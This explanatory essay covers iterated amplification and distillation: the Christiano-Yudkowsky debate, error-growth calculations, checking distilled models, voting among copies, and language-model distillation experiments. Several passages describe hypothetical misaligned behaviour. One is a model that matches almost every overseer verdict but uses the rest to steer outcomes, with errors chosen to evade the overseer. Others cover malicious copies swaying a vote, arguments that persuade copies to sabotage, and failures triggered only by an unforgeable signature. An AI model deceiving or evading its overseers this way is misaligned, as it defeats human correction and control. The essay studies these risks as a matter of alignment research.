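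Möhn wrote that his other results either confirmed his understanding of the program or were useless because of his own mistakes. He worked on the project from June 2019 to February 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explained that his funding from Christiano had run out and that two grant applications had failed. He published no results from the planned comparison with reinforcement learning. His one positive finding concerns a tiny model on easy tasks. It doesn't show how high a failure rate the method can tolerate, whether the gain lasts over many rounds, or what happens when the overseer's failures follow a pattern.

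### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote one of the most detailed critiques, which appeared with Christiano's comments alongside the objections.

Yudkowsky doubted that a system made of good parts would itself be good. He argued that honest people could carry out the steps of a large computation without anyone knowing what it was doing, and their honesty would not affect the result. His example was a system of helpers who each work for one day, know arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks without blindly running a program that none of them understood. Overseers who don't understand what the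 steps do together cannot stop many of the wrong replies, so r in the error formula would be high.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can carry out a misaligned computation, and said he had never argued otherwise. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, so he hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He saw the disagreement as largely about whether people can break difficult thinking into pieces, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

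Another objection was that the process has no outside measure of performance. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that plays Go a little better when it runs for longer. One could train a second network to reproduce its state after 100 steps, run that one for longer, and repeat. The process would stop improving once extra time no longer helped the original network, and training would include no game results that could reveal this. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people with enough time to reach good enough answers.

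The dispute about distillation itself was over inexact imitation. Yudkowsky found the scheme interesting because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. He wanted to know how fast this assurance disappears as the imitation gets worse, and argued that it depends on the kind of inexactness. A copy that behaved exactly like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would probably still be safe. A copy that only passed as human in conversation could have any flaw that people can't detect. An imitation that was close by some numerical measure of its output could still differ in harmful ways.

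He illustrated the last problem with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals. Similarly, an X could match 99.9 percent of the verdicts on transit designs and use the other 0.1 percent to steer the city towards something the overseer would reject.

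Yudkowsky considered a vast group of imitated people exchanging a quadrillion messages, where an attacker could corrupt the result by altering only a billion of them, or one in a million. He estimated that getting thousand-to-one evidence against a single model that cheated this way would take around seven million comparisons with a real person, each involving a day of thought. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a roughly constant number of comparisons per bad model.

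Christiano also agreed that imitating the person exactly is harder than outperforming them, and said his approach did not depend on exact imitation. He expected the imitations to "mess up all over the place" and wanted to arrange training so that being much less competent would not make X misaligned. He proposed having a smarter overseer inspect how X reaches its answers, and having researchers search for situations in which X would behave badly. If either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

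The two men agreed that prediction errors would be common but disagreed about what the errors would be like. If X fails only through lack of ability, its mistakes resemble the ones in the 2018 puzzles, and an overseer can limit the total by stopping enough of them. But if X's mistakes are in effect chosen to get past the overseer, the average error rate isn't reassuring, however low it is.

The proposal's defenders add that in every round, the best aligned system so far supervises one that is only slightly more capable, so each round only has to preserve alignment across a small gap. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that even the first round needs a learning system powerful enough to develop goals of its own, so the process might never have a sound start. Yudkowsky also said he would take the scheme seriously only if imitations of groups of imitations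 still reliably preserved the goodness of the original people.

### Hidden errors

Another critic expected the scheme to fail even if it had almost everything it needed, including a flawless overseer and a working method for combining copies. He was concerned with corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help its operators and accept their corrections. Copies that check one another will remove any error an aligned agent can recognize, but an error that no copy recognizes reappears in many different forms across thousands of copies in the next round, and the next X learns from all of them.

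A version of the earlier calculation shows why such errors could go unnoticed for several rounds. Suppose distillation adds recognizable errors at a rate of 0.99 percent per round, with r = 0.2, and hidden errors at a rate of 0.01 percent per round, with r = 2.

| Round | Recognizable errors | Hidden errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.23% | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.24% | 0.31% | 1.5% |
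| 7 | 1.24% | 1.27% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.24% | 10.23% | 11.5% |

The total barely rises for five rounds, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it was settling. By the tenth round, almost nine-tenths of the errors are of the hidden kind. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the kind of error with the highest factor eventually dominates if that factor is above 1, however rare it was at first.

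The critic expected hidden errors to arise because X has no access to the overseer's memories. Suppose an overseer rejects a design because she remembers that the riverside station flooded when she was a child. X receives only the design and her verdict, and may infer that she dislikes long bridges. Its replies to her in the next round then reflect this mistaken preference, mixed with much sound advice.

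Christiano regarded this loss of information as a general problem of learning from people, not a fatal flaw specific to iterated amplification. The critic disagreed, because a person learning how someone else makes decisions can ask questions, while X only receives the verdicts. A training procedure could let X ask about puzzling verdicts, but the 2018 procedure did not.

The critic compared the outcome to a random walk with very many tiny steps. Agreement among the copies keeps each X close to its predecessor, but nothing pulls it back towards the original overseer. This drift grows more slowly than the doubling in the table. If each round moves X by the same distance in a random direction, the expected drift grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred rounds take it about ten times as far as one. If every round moves X in the same direction, a hundred rounds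 take it a hundred times as far. The critic thought his argument needed all of the problems he listed, which also included scarce training data and a world that changes after training, so solving one of them might be enough to answer it.

### Amplifying only once

If repeated distillation makes errors grow, one could distill only once. In a forum discussion, a reader skeptical of iteration proposed training a model to imitate individual people, then combining a very large number of these imitations in one step. The reader guessed that imitations of the 100 or 1,000 best researchers, working together much faster than real people, might be all that anyone would need.

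The error bound gives iteration less of an advantage than it seems to. Five rounds with two subanswers each represent a tree of 31 people, as does imitating all 31 people directly in the same arrangement. If each imitation has a 1 percent chance of an error and any error spoils the result, the bound is 31 percent in both cases. The bound depends on the number of imitated people, which iteration doesn't reduce because it only moves them inside X.

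A single amplification does have other benefits. People can inspect every message between the imitated people and check each imitation directly against a real person. No model learns from verdicts based on an earlier model's mistakes, so a mistaken preference like the one about bridges cannot pass from one generation to the next.

The drawback is the computation needed to run the whole group for every question. The reader suggested training another model to approximate the whole group's output, but that model would also be distilled. It would have to learn the largest possible jump in one step, from training examples that each require running the entire group, as the reader acknowledged. It would also be limited by how much work fits into one call.

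Another participant defended iteration by arguing that repeated amplification might lead different starting models to the same few end points. Flaws in the first model would then matter less, just as the effect of a bad round fades when r is below 1. In chess, winning games drives this convergence. For general questions, the participant could only suggest that longer reflection and consultation with others might drive it, and the end point would still have to be good. The skeptic accepted that a single amplification does not produce this convergence, but remained unsure which design was more promising.

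## Checking the distilled model and correcting its errors

Hidden errors can grow for several rounds while the overall error rate barely changes, so the people running the training have to look for them deliberately. The most direct check is to have both X and the amplified process answer questions X has not trained on, then compare the answers.

### How many slow verdicts a check needs

Suppose X matches the verdict on every one of n randomly chosen test questions. If its distillation error is d, the chance of such a clean result is

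(1 − d)^n ≈ exp(−d × n)

If X departs from a fraction d of verdicts, the chance of seeing no disagreements on n questions falls to 5 percent when d × n is about 3. Finding no disagreements therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any d above about 3/n. Showing that X departs from fewer than 0.1 percent of verdicts requires about 3,000 fresh verdicts with no disagreements. At five hours each, the verdicts take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person.

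A single disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would then take about 4,700 verdicts. A good model can also fail the test by chance. If X's true error rate were 0.05 percent, half the 0.1 percent limit, it would get through 3,000 questions without a disagreement only 22 percent of the time.

Later rounds need much tighter checks. Ten rounds without correction require an error rate below roughly one in ten thousand. Showing that a model meets this takes 30,000 verdicts, or 75 years of one person's work, and every round needs its own check.

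The overseer's own inconsistency makes the comparison even harder. If the overseer would reach a different verdict 5 percent of the time when asked the same question again, even a perfect imitator would seem wrong on about 5 percent of questions. One would have to measure how often the overseer disagrees with themselves and check whether the model disagrees with the overseer more often than that. At a 5 percent rate, it takes about 47,500 verdicts to reduce the standard error of the measured rate to 0.1 percentage points.

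Checking each level of difficulty separately is useful, because mistakes on the easiest questions multiply most in later rounds and those questions are also the quickest to check. An overseer might need one minute to work out the yearly interest on a construction loan, so 3,000 such checks would take 50 hours. The overseer could accept a looser bound for whole comparisons of transit designs, where 300 checks would take 1,500 hours and, if they found no errors, would bound the error rate at about 1 percent.

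People can catch errors that X shares with the amplified process by doing the copies' work themselves on a few questions. At 15 minutes per piece of work, a verdict after five rounds takes 31 pieces, or about eight hours, and a verdict after ten rounds takes 1,023 pieces, or about 256 hours. Even a few verdicts produced this way could expose a large error that all the copies share, such as maintenance estimates that are always 20 percent too low.

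### Searching for rare failures

Random questions are a poor way to find rare failures. If X recommends cutting off a hospital on one question in a million, a random test of 3,000 questions has a 0.3 percent chance of including such a case. Over ten million questions in real use, X would make about ten such recommendations on average.

Checking works better when it targets questions that X is likely to get wrong. In the 2018 procedure, the model H' learned to make the overseer's decisions, so a program can run an automated version of the amplified process on a very large number of questions. The program can then send a person only the questions where the automated answer differs from X's direct answer.

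For example, the program might flag 1 percent of a million questions. The overseer gives slow verdicts on 300 flagged questions and finds X wrong on 30, so the flagged group adds about 0.1 percent to X's overall error rate. If the overseer also finds no errors in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged questions, undetected errors in that group could still add up to about 0.1 percent more. Checking flagged questions finds many of X's mistakes with few slow verdicts, but the bound on the rest still depends on the random sample. The program also misses any mistake that X and the automated process make together, which is likely when both rely on the same flawed subanswers.

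People or another model can also search for inputs that make X fail badly. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano estimated how far people could get in searching for "attacks", messages that cause a careful person to stop behaving cooperatively, for instance because of a clever but misleading argument. One person trying a message every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, and ten people get through two million. He guessed that some deliberate selection would find attacks between 10 and 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so such a team could test the equivalent of about 100 million random messages a year.

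Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random messages would not contain an attack, and quite unsafe assuming this for 10^30 messages. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. These are guesses. Also, 30 seconds is only long enough to catch failures that someone can recognize quickly. A search might take a second to propose a transit plan with inflated forecasts, but an overseer could need hours to find the flaw.

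This kind of search can't find every failure. For example, X might behave badly only when a document carries a digital signature that nobody can forge yet, so no adversary could write a document that triggers the failure. To make the adversary's job easier, Christiano suggested letting it describe a type of situation without producing an actual example. Judging how X would behave in a situation that is only described probably requires inspecting how X works internally.

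It is unclear whether the search would keep up as X improves. In one exchange about similar schemes, a skeptic expected each model to be at most as well aligned as the one before it. Someone replied that a more powerful model is also better at finding inputs that cause misbehavior, so its successor can train on a wider variety of situations. That helps only if the searching model does not have the same blind spot.

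### Three copies and a vote

In Christiano's 2016 proposal for reliability amplification, three copies discuss a single decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves or rejects each proposal, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Let e be the chance that one copy fails, and assume that the copies fail independently. The chance that at least two of them fail is

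3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small

In that case the group fails as well. Exactly one copy fails with a probability of about 3e, and then the result depends on the other two. If the group chose at random, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, so the group would fail about as often as a single copy. If the two sound copies always recognize a good proposal, the group's error falls to about 3e². In general, if the bad proposal wins with probability q,

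group error ≈ 3 × q × e + 3e²

When e is 1 percent, the group's error is about 0.03 percent if q is zero and 0.33 percent if q is 10 percent. Christiano argued that any real advantage over chance would be enough to start with, because one can repeat the procedure with groups in place of single copies.

He thought such a step was necessary whenever X imitates the amplified process. He also wrote the voting scheme into the code for ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification.

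### Voting in every round

Suppose the overseer needs ten subanswers for each verdict, and three copies vote on each one. If, as before, any wrong subanswer spoils the verdict, the next round's error is about

d + 10 × 3e² = d + 30e²

| Round | No voting, d = 0.5% | Voting, d = 0.5% | Voting, d = 0.8% | Voting, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0.58% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
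| 3 | 55.5% | 0.60% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | No useful bound | 0.61% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | No useful bound | 0.61% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 13 | No useful bound | 0.61% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Long run | No useful bound | 0.61% | 1.33% | Keeps growing |

The error stops changing when e = d + 30e², which gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 120d)) / 60

The error settles only if the distillation error d is at most 1/120, or about 0.83 percent. When d is 0.5 percent, the error settles near 0.6 percent. When d is 1 percent, it never settles, but it grows so slowly at first that someone watching the first five rounds might think it had.

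Voting can also reverse only a limited rise in error. With d at 0.5 percent, the error returns to 0.6 percent after a bad round if it has not gone above about 2.7 percent. If a bad round pushes it to 3 percent, it rises to 3.2 percent in the next round and 3.6 percent in the one after, and it keeps growing from there.

With k subanswers per verdict, d has to stay below 1/(12k). For two subanswers, that limit is a lenient 4.2 percent, but it gets stricter as the overseer splits questions more finely. The sound copies also have to recognize bad proposals very reliably. When the bad proposal sometimes wins, each error in one round leads to about 3 × q × k errors in the next. With ten subanswers, that number stays below one only if q is less than 1/30.

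Voting triples the number of calls to X, from 10 to 30 per verdict, and the copies lose time to discussion. Christiano therefore asked when the two kinds of amplification together produce a gain. Let capability amplification raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′, and let reliability amplification lower capability by Δ and divide the failure rate by R. A mixture of the two improves both if

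Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose a capability step adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability step removes 1 unit and makes failures a third as common. Two capability steps and five reliability steps add 6 units and remove 5, for a net gain of 1. Failures become 100/243, or about 41%, as common as before, so the system is both more capable and more reliable. If each reliability step removed 1.5 units, no combination of these steps could improve both.

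Christiano considered this condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". If voting reduces the error rate from e to about 3e², the condition is much easier to meet, because the benefit grows without limit as e shrinks. The amplified process must also remain efficient enough to supply X's training signal.

### When copies make the same mistake

The eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem explains why voting seems promising. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with calibrated confidence. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent.

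*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and the average correlation between two voters being right is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if the voters are independent, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated. N correlated voters are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, three copies are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than two.

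Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging reduces error. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough numerical estimates and were also used in the study of slow human judgments. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers had been independent and unbiased.

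Copies of the same model mostly shared their errors. A model's average error on each question accounted for a median of 91 percent of the variation in error across questions, so thirty copies gave about as much information as 1.1 independent guesses. Once the researchers subtracted that average error, the remaining errors of two copies were uncorrelated. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which explained only about a sixth of the shared error. The study did not identify the other causes.

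Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged. An overseer who treated this growing agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. A copy that revised its answer without seeing any others improved at least as much as one that debated. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with single-model teams, but no mixture significantly outperformed the best single-model team. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may behave differently.

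Voting on multiple-choice questions has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, from which the paper concludes that the group knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include a correct one 98.7 percent of the time.

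*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and found that models with the same developer or architecture do too. Two closely related Llama models gave the same answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Later rounds are supposed to make X more accurate, so voting may help less as training goes on.

On some tasks, though, voting works very well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the program made separate calls to a fairly small language model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It finished the puzzle without an error.

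If a single call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each move is correct with probability p = 99.9 percent and the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the whole million-move puzzle succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, it would essentially never succeed. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

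The voting worked because the model's errors on individual moves were mostly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But a few moves were harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. The program also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from a confused start. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. X's short, direct answers would offer fewer such warning signs.

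The puzzle was also favorable because every call received the full strategy and the current position, each move had one correct answer, and the designers knew how to split the task. The main condition, according to Meyerson and colleagues, is that the right answer must be reasonably likely and no wrong answer may be more likely. Fermi questions fail that condition when a model errs in the same direction every time.

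The comparison suggests an easy test to run before relying on votes. When a check reveals a mistake by X, one can ask X the same question several more times. If most of the new answers are right, voting will probably remove the mistake, but if X repeats the error, adding more copies will not help.

A commenter on Christiano's 2016 post objected that combining three identical agents is not useful. Christiano assumes that the three policies are drawn from a distribution of possible policies, but three calls to a trained X all use the same network. Training three separate models would make their failures more independent, but would take roughly three times as much compute as distilling one.

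### What else voting assumes

A vote works best when a question has one right answer. Christiano gave an example in which each copy picks at random from 99 acceptable answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot agree, the group cannot tell the bad answer from the rest or reduce its error below 1 percent. Similarly, three copies might propose three sensible transit plans with different routes. The sound copies then have to judge each other's plans, which is harder than noticing that two answers match.

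The problem gets worse when a task takes several steps. Each copy may have a different plan in mind, and choosing one copy's first step commits the group to that plan. If that copy fails later, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano proposed that the copies build a shared account of the plan that any of them could use, though he did not show that they could always do this.

He also assumed that the copies have similar abilities. If one is malicious and much more capable than the others, it can win the discussion even when it is wrong. A malicious copy that is no smarter than the rest can still favor one of the two sound proposals, perhaps the one that is slightly more likely to fail. Copies of one X have equal ability by design, but a copy that tries to persuade could have an advantage over copies that only try to be accurate.

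Finally, each copy has to spend part of its time criticizing the others' proposals. If a copy has an hour for a cost estimate and spends 20 minutes on discussion, it has only 40 minutes left to work on it. Christiano was not sure how to make up for this loss, or whether it was possible.

### Questions that defeat every copy

The table shows five ways X could average 1 percent error, and the error in each case after a majority vote of three copies. It assumes that on each question the copies fail independently and give the same wrong answer when they fail.

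| Where X fails | Error of one copy | Error of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every question | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% of the time on one question in 10 | 1% | 0.28% |
| 50% of the time on one question in 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 80% of the time on one question in 80 | 1% | 1.12% |
| Always, on one question in 100 | 1% | 1% |

A commenter noticed that Christiano's argument needs the chance of failure to be small on every input. Christiano confirmed this and explained that he counted a policy as benign only if it is benign on all inputs. The commenter then wondered what caused the occasional failures. If particular inputs caused them, some inputs would presumably make the copies fail every time. If not, it was hard to see why a sound agent would ever fail.

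Christiano treats inputs that make every copy fail as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He imagines that on one day in a million he might have an irresistible urge to do harm. A large group of copies of him could handle that, since two would rarely have the urge on the same day. But if a clever argument persuaded him to sabotage the group's work, ten copies shown the same argument would all do so too.

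His proposed solution is to split a question so finely that no copy sees all of it. A copy may be vulnerable to a long, carefully written argument for a transit plan but is probably safe with the question "how many people does this bus hold?" Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity kA, and the simplest questions, which nobody can split further, have complexity k0. If kA is larger than k0, and every question above k0 splits into simpler pieces, the group can break up any question complex enough to contain an attack before a copy sees it whole. Repeating the process should keep increasing the complexity of the simplest successful attack.

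Christiano measured complexity by imagining someone choosing a question at random. If a question Q comes up with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Half of the time, the randomly chosen question would be a subquestion of another random question. A subquestion is then simpler than the original if many different questions could have led to it. With 16 subquestions per question, nobody should be able to guess the original from one subquestion with a probability above 1/32, so each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about the original. In the end, he did not think this was the right definition.

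Splitting tasks this finely loses some abilities. A translator often relies on a feel for the whole sentence that they cannot explain in steps. If no copy is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and with enough splitting the group may be reduced to looking up words in a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses as long as the group could still learn and reason about anything else. He later concluded that this way of splitting could not solve the problem on its own, although he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

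Distillation can also undo the protection, because the distilled X reads a developer's whole proposal in one call, while each copy in the amplified process might see only a few lines. X may therefore be misled by an argument that the process resists. It learns to resist such arguments only if its training questions include enough of them, which adversarial search can supply.

### Sending uncertain questions to the slow process

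In the third project that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2019, the system runs the distilled model once on each question and then decides whether the question also needs the slower amplified process.

They described two ways to make this decision. One is to run both processes on every training question and train the system to decide whether the slow one is worth its cost. The other is to train X to be calibrated and run the slow process whenever its confidence is too low. How low is too low depends on the stakes. If X is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs L and the slow process costs c, running the slow process pays when

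(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong transit decision does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of work, and the slow process takes five hours to reach a verdict, then the slow process is worth using whenever the distilled model has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. This assumes that the slow process would correct the mistake.

Referring only some questions to the slow process could save a lot of time. Suppose X is wrong on 1 percent of questions, and the system refers 5 percent of all questions, including four-fifths of those X gets wrong. If the slow process answers the referred questions correctly, the error rate falls to 0.2 percent. Averaged over all questions, the slow process takes 15 minutes per question instead of five hours.

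The slow process also uses copies of X, which may refer their own subquestions to the slow process. If each run has ten subquestions and 5 percent of them are referred, each run leads on average to half a further run, and a referred question needs an average of two runs in total. At a referral rate of 9 percent, it needs ten. At 10 percent or more, the expected work keeps growing with every extra level, and the system moves back towards the enormous tree that distillation was supposed to replace.

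Evans and colleagues also suggested skipping the slow process during training on types of questions that X already answers perfectly. This would save the overseer a lot of time, but it would remove the fresh verdicts that could reveal new mistakes on those questions, so the slow process would still have to run on a small random sample of them. Evans and colleagues did not run the project, so their work provides no experimental evidence for these ideas.

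The method fails when X is confidently wrong. One way to estimate X's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how much its answers vary, but the Fermi results suggest that this is unreliable. Fortuna and Bertalanič's figures imply that a model's answers to the same question typically varied only about a third as much as their shared error did, so answers can agree closely and still be far from the truth. Confidence is also hardest to calibrate on unfamiliar questions, where the slow process is most needed.

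### Tracing a mistake and training it away

Evidence from the world sometimes reveals an error, for example if a new transit line's repair bills turn out 20 percent higher than the verdict predicted. In an online discussion, one supporter of amplification suggested working backwards from the correct answer. The overseer asks which subanswer would have to change to make the verdict right, then repeats the question one level down. In a tree with ten levels and two subquestions at each split, this means examining about 20 of more than 2,000 subanswers.

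Another participant pointed out that the mistake might lie in how the overseer combined the subanswers, even if each one was correct. Several subanswers might also explain the error equally well. Distillation makes the error harder to trace because one call to X has replaced the lower levels, so the overseer would have to run the amplified process again at each level. Christiano did not expect to use this kind of tracing. He preferred to add each failure to a store of experience and rely on the process that makes decisions from that store. This left open how the process could use a large store efficiently.

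One could also train X to notice and correct its own mistakes. A method that seems natural is to insert errors into correct worked solutions and train a model to find and fix them, since the errors are easy to make and their corrections are known. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*.

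The study used three small language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. Training rewarded the models for producing the statement and the correction, but not for reproducing the error. A second version of each model was trained only on correct solutions.

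The training worked on inserted errors but mostly failed on errors that the models made themselves. On Sudoku, the model based on Qwen recognized 94 percent of inserted errors but only 8 percent of natural ones, which came from the version trained on correct solutions. On multiplication, the model based on Gemma recognized 83 percent of inserted errors and 20 percent of natural ones. The Qwen model did better at recognizing multiplication errors, with 100 percent of inserted and 78 percent of natural ones, but it corrected only 40 percent of the natural errors, compared with 99 percent of the inserted ones. When a model recognized a mistake but failed to fix it, it usually repeated the same wrong step.

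The extra training raised final accuracy by less than 5 percent on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 percent for two of the models and did not improve it for the third.

Wu and colleagues designed the inserted errors after studying the models' own mistakes. In a test on multiplication, the program that produced the errors could reproduce more than 95 percent of those mistakes exactly. The researchers concluded that the context made the difference. A model's own errors appear at steps where it finds the wrong answer likely, whereas inserted errors can appear anywhere. The study did not establish the mechanism, and the models and tasks were very small.

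The result also matters for testing an overseer. One might measure how well the checks in the amplified process work by planting errors in X's replies and counting how many the overseer stops. If the checks stopped 94 percent of planted errors, and each verdict used two subanswers, one would expect each error to lead to only 0.12 errors in the next round, and the total to settle quickly. But if they stopped only 8 percent of X's own errors, each of those would lead to 1.84, and the errors would grow from round to round. An overseer may not resemble these small models, but tests of the checks should include mistakes that X actually made.

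The disagreements that a search finds are the distilled model X's own mistakes, so fresh verdicts on those questions are better training material than invented errors. Once X has trained on those questions, they can no longer serve as a test, and its developers need a new random sample. Repeating the test until X passes weakens the result. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a test that allows no errors on 3,000 questions. If its developers retrain and retest it 20 times without improving it, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once.

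## What language-model experiments show about repeated distillation

Since 2021, researchers have trained language models on the output of slower procedures, often built from the same model. These experiments resemble iterated amplification to different degrees, and many stopped after one round. In most, a known answer or an automatic test outside the loop could catch mistakes, but in a few, people judged the answers with nothing to check them against, as with the transit designs.

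### Book summaries judged by people

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels that averaged over 100,000 words, though the models could read only 2,048 tokens (short pieces of words) at a time. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries of about a dozen passages for the model to summarize, and this repeated until one summary covered the book. Human overseers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on both.

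Someone judging a summary high in the tree saw only the summaries beneath it. Collecting judgments from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. But judges who saw only summaries could approve one that accurately repeated an error from the level below. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal, and nobody working from that summary alone could have caught the mistake.

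For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. The best large model received a 6 on over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 on over 15 percent, but on average it did much worse than people. Ratings for whole books were also much lower than ratings for any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating at each level, as the error bound predicts, but they did not measure the error rate per level.

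Training on more of the tree did not help. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. This is possibly because every update changed the summaries the model wrote, so the higher levels kept receiving text unlike their training data. More training on the lowest level generally improved the level above, which fits the earlier calculation that mistakes on the easiest questions count most.

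Wu and colleagues left out the distillation step, which would have trained a model to go straight from a book to its summary, because that model would have had to read far more text at once. Distillation would also have saved little work. If each summary combines ten others, a tree with three levels of combining has 1,000 passages at the bottom and 111 summaries above them, and a distilled model would still have to read all the passages. Distillation saves more on a question like the interest on a construction loan, where X can learn to answer without redoing the work on the subquestions.

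### Training a model on its own conclusions

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) trained a model without people supplying or checking the answers. The researchers gave the model questions and had it write several chains of reasoning for each one. They kept every chain that led to the most common answer and trained the model on those chains.

A commenter in an online discussion compared training a language model on the conclusions of its own reasoning to iterated amplification. The commenter reasoned that if the model roughly simulates a person, this is like training a new model on the conclusions of simulated people who have thought about a problem. The commenter saw a chance for skeptics to look for real failures, either in how far the gains go or in how well aligned the amplified systems are.

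The method relies on the majority being right. Suppose the model writes 15 chains, each chain is right 60 percent of the time, and all the wrong chains agree. The majority is then right 79 percent of the time. If the model learns to reproduce the majority answers at the same frequencies, the next vote is right 99 percent of the time. But if each chain starts out right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 21 percent of the time in the first round and less than 1 percent in the second. After two rounds the chains agree almost perfectly in both cases, so their agreement can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

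### Distilling a slow judge

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, ran slow prompting procedures on many examples and used the results to train models to give the final answer directly. The title borrows psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). As in the first distillation of iterated amplification, the training data included the final answers but not the reasoning that produced them.

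One of the procedures was Branch-Solve-Merge, a slow judge that decides which of two responses to a request is better (*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, 2023). The model plans how to split the judgment into parts, handles each part separately, and combines the results into a verdict. This is very close to an overseer consulting copies of X, except that the overseer is also a model. The procedure raised agreement with human judges by up to 26 percent. It also reduced bias towards longer responses and bias from a response's position in the pair by up to half.

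The distilled judge outscored the slow judge it learned from on MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. At first sight this is odd, since a perfect copy would only have matched it. The likely explanation is filtering. The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails at Chain of Thought*, a press account of the work, explains that the researchers kept only some of the slow answers, for example those that stayed consistent. Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses 70 percent of the time, and one keeps only the cases where two independent runs agree. The share of correct verdicts among those is

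0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84 percent

The student trains on better verdicts than its teacher usually gives. But the filter discards 42 percent of the cases, probably including the hardest ones. If an overseer wavered over a transit plan, the filter would remove the plan from X's training data, and X would have to guess how to judge similar plans.

Yu and colleagues tried distilling four slow procedures on five kinds of task. Among those that distilled well, one has the model rephrase a question before answering it, and another removes biasing material from the question. The distilled versions of these two gave results similar to the slow versions while generating far less text.

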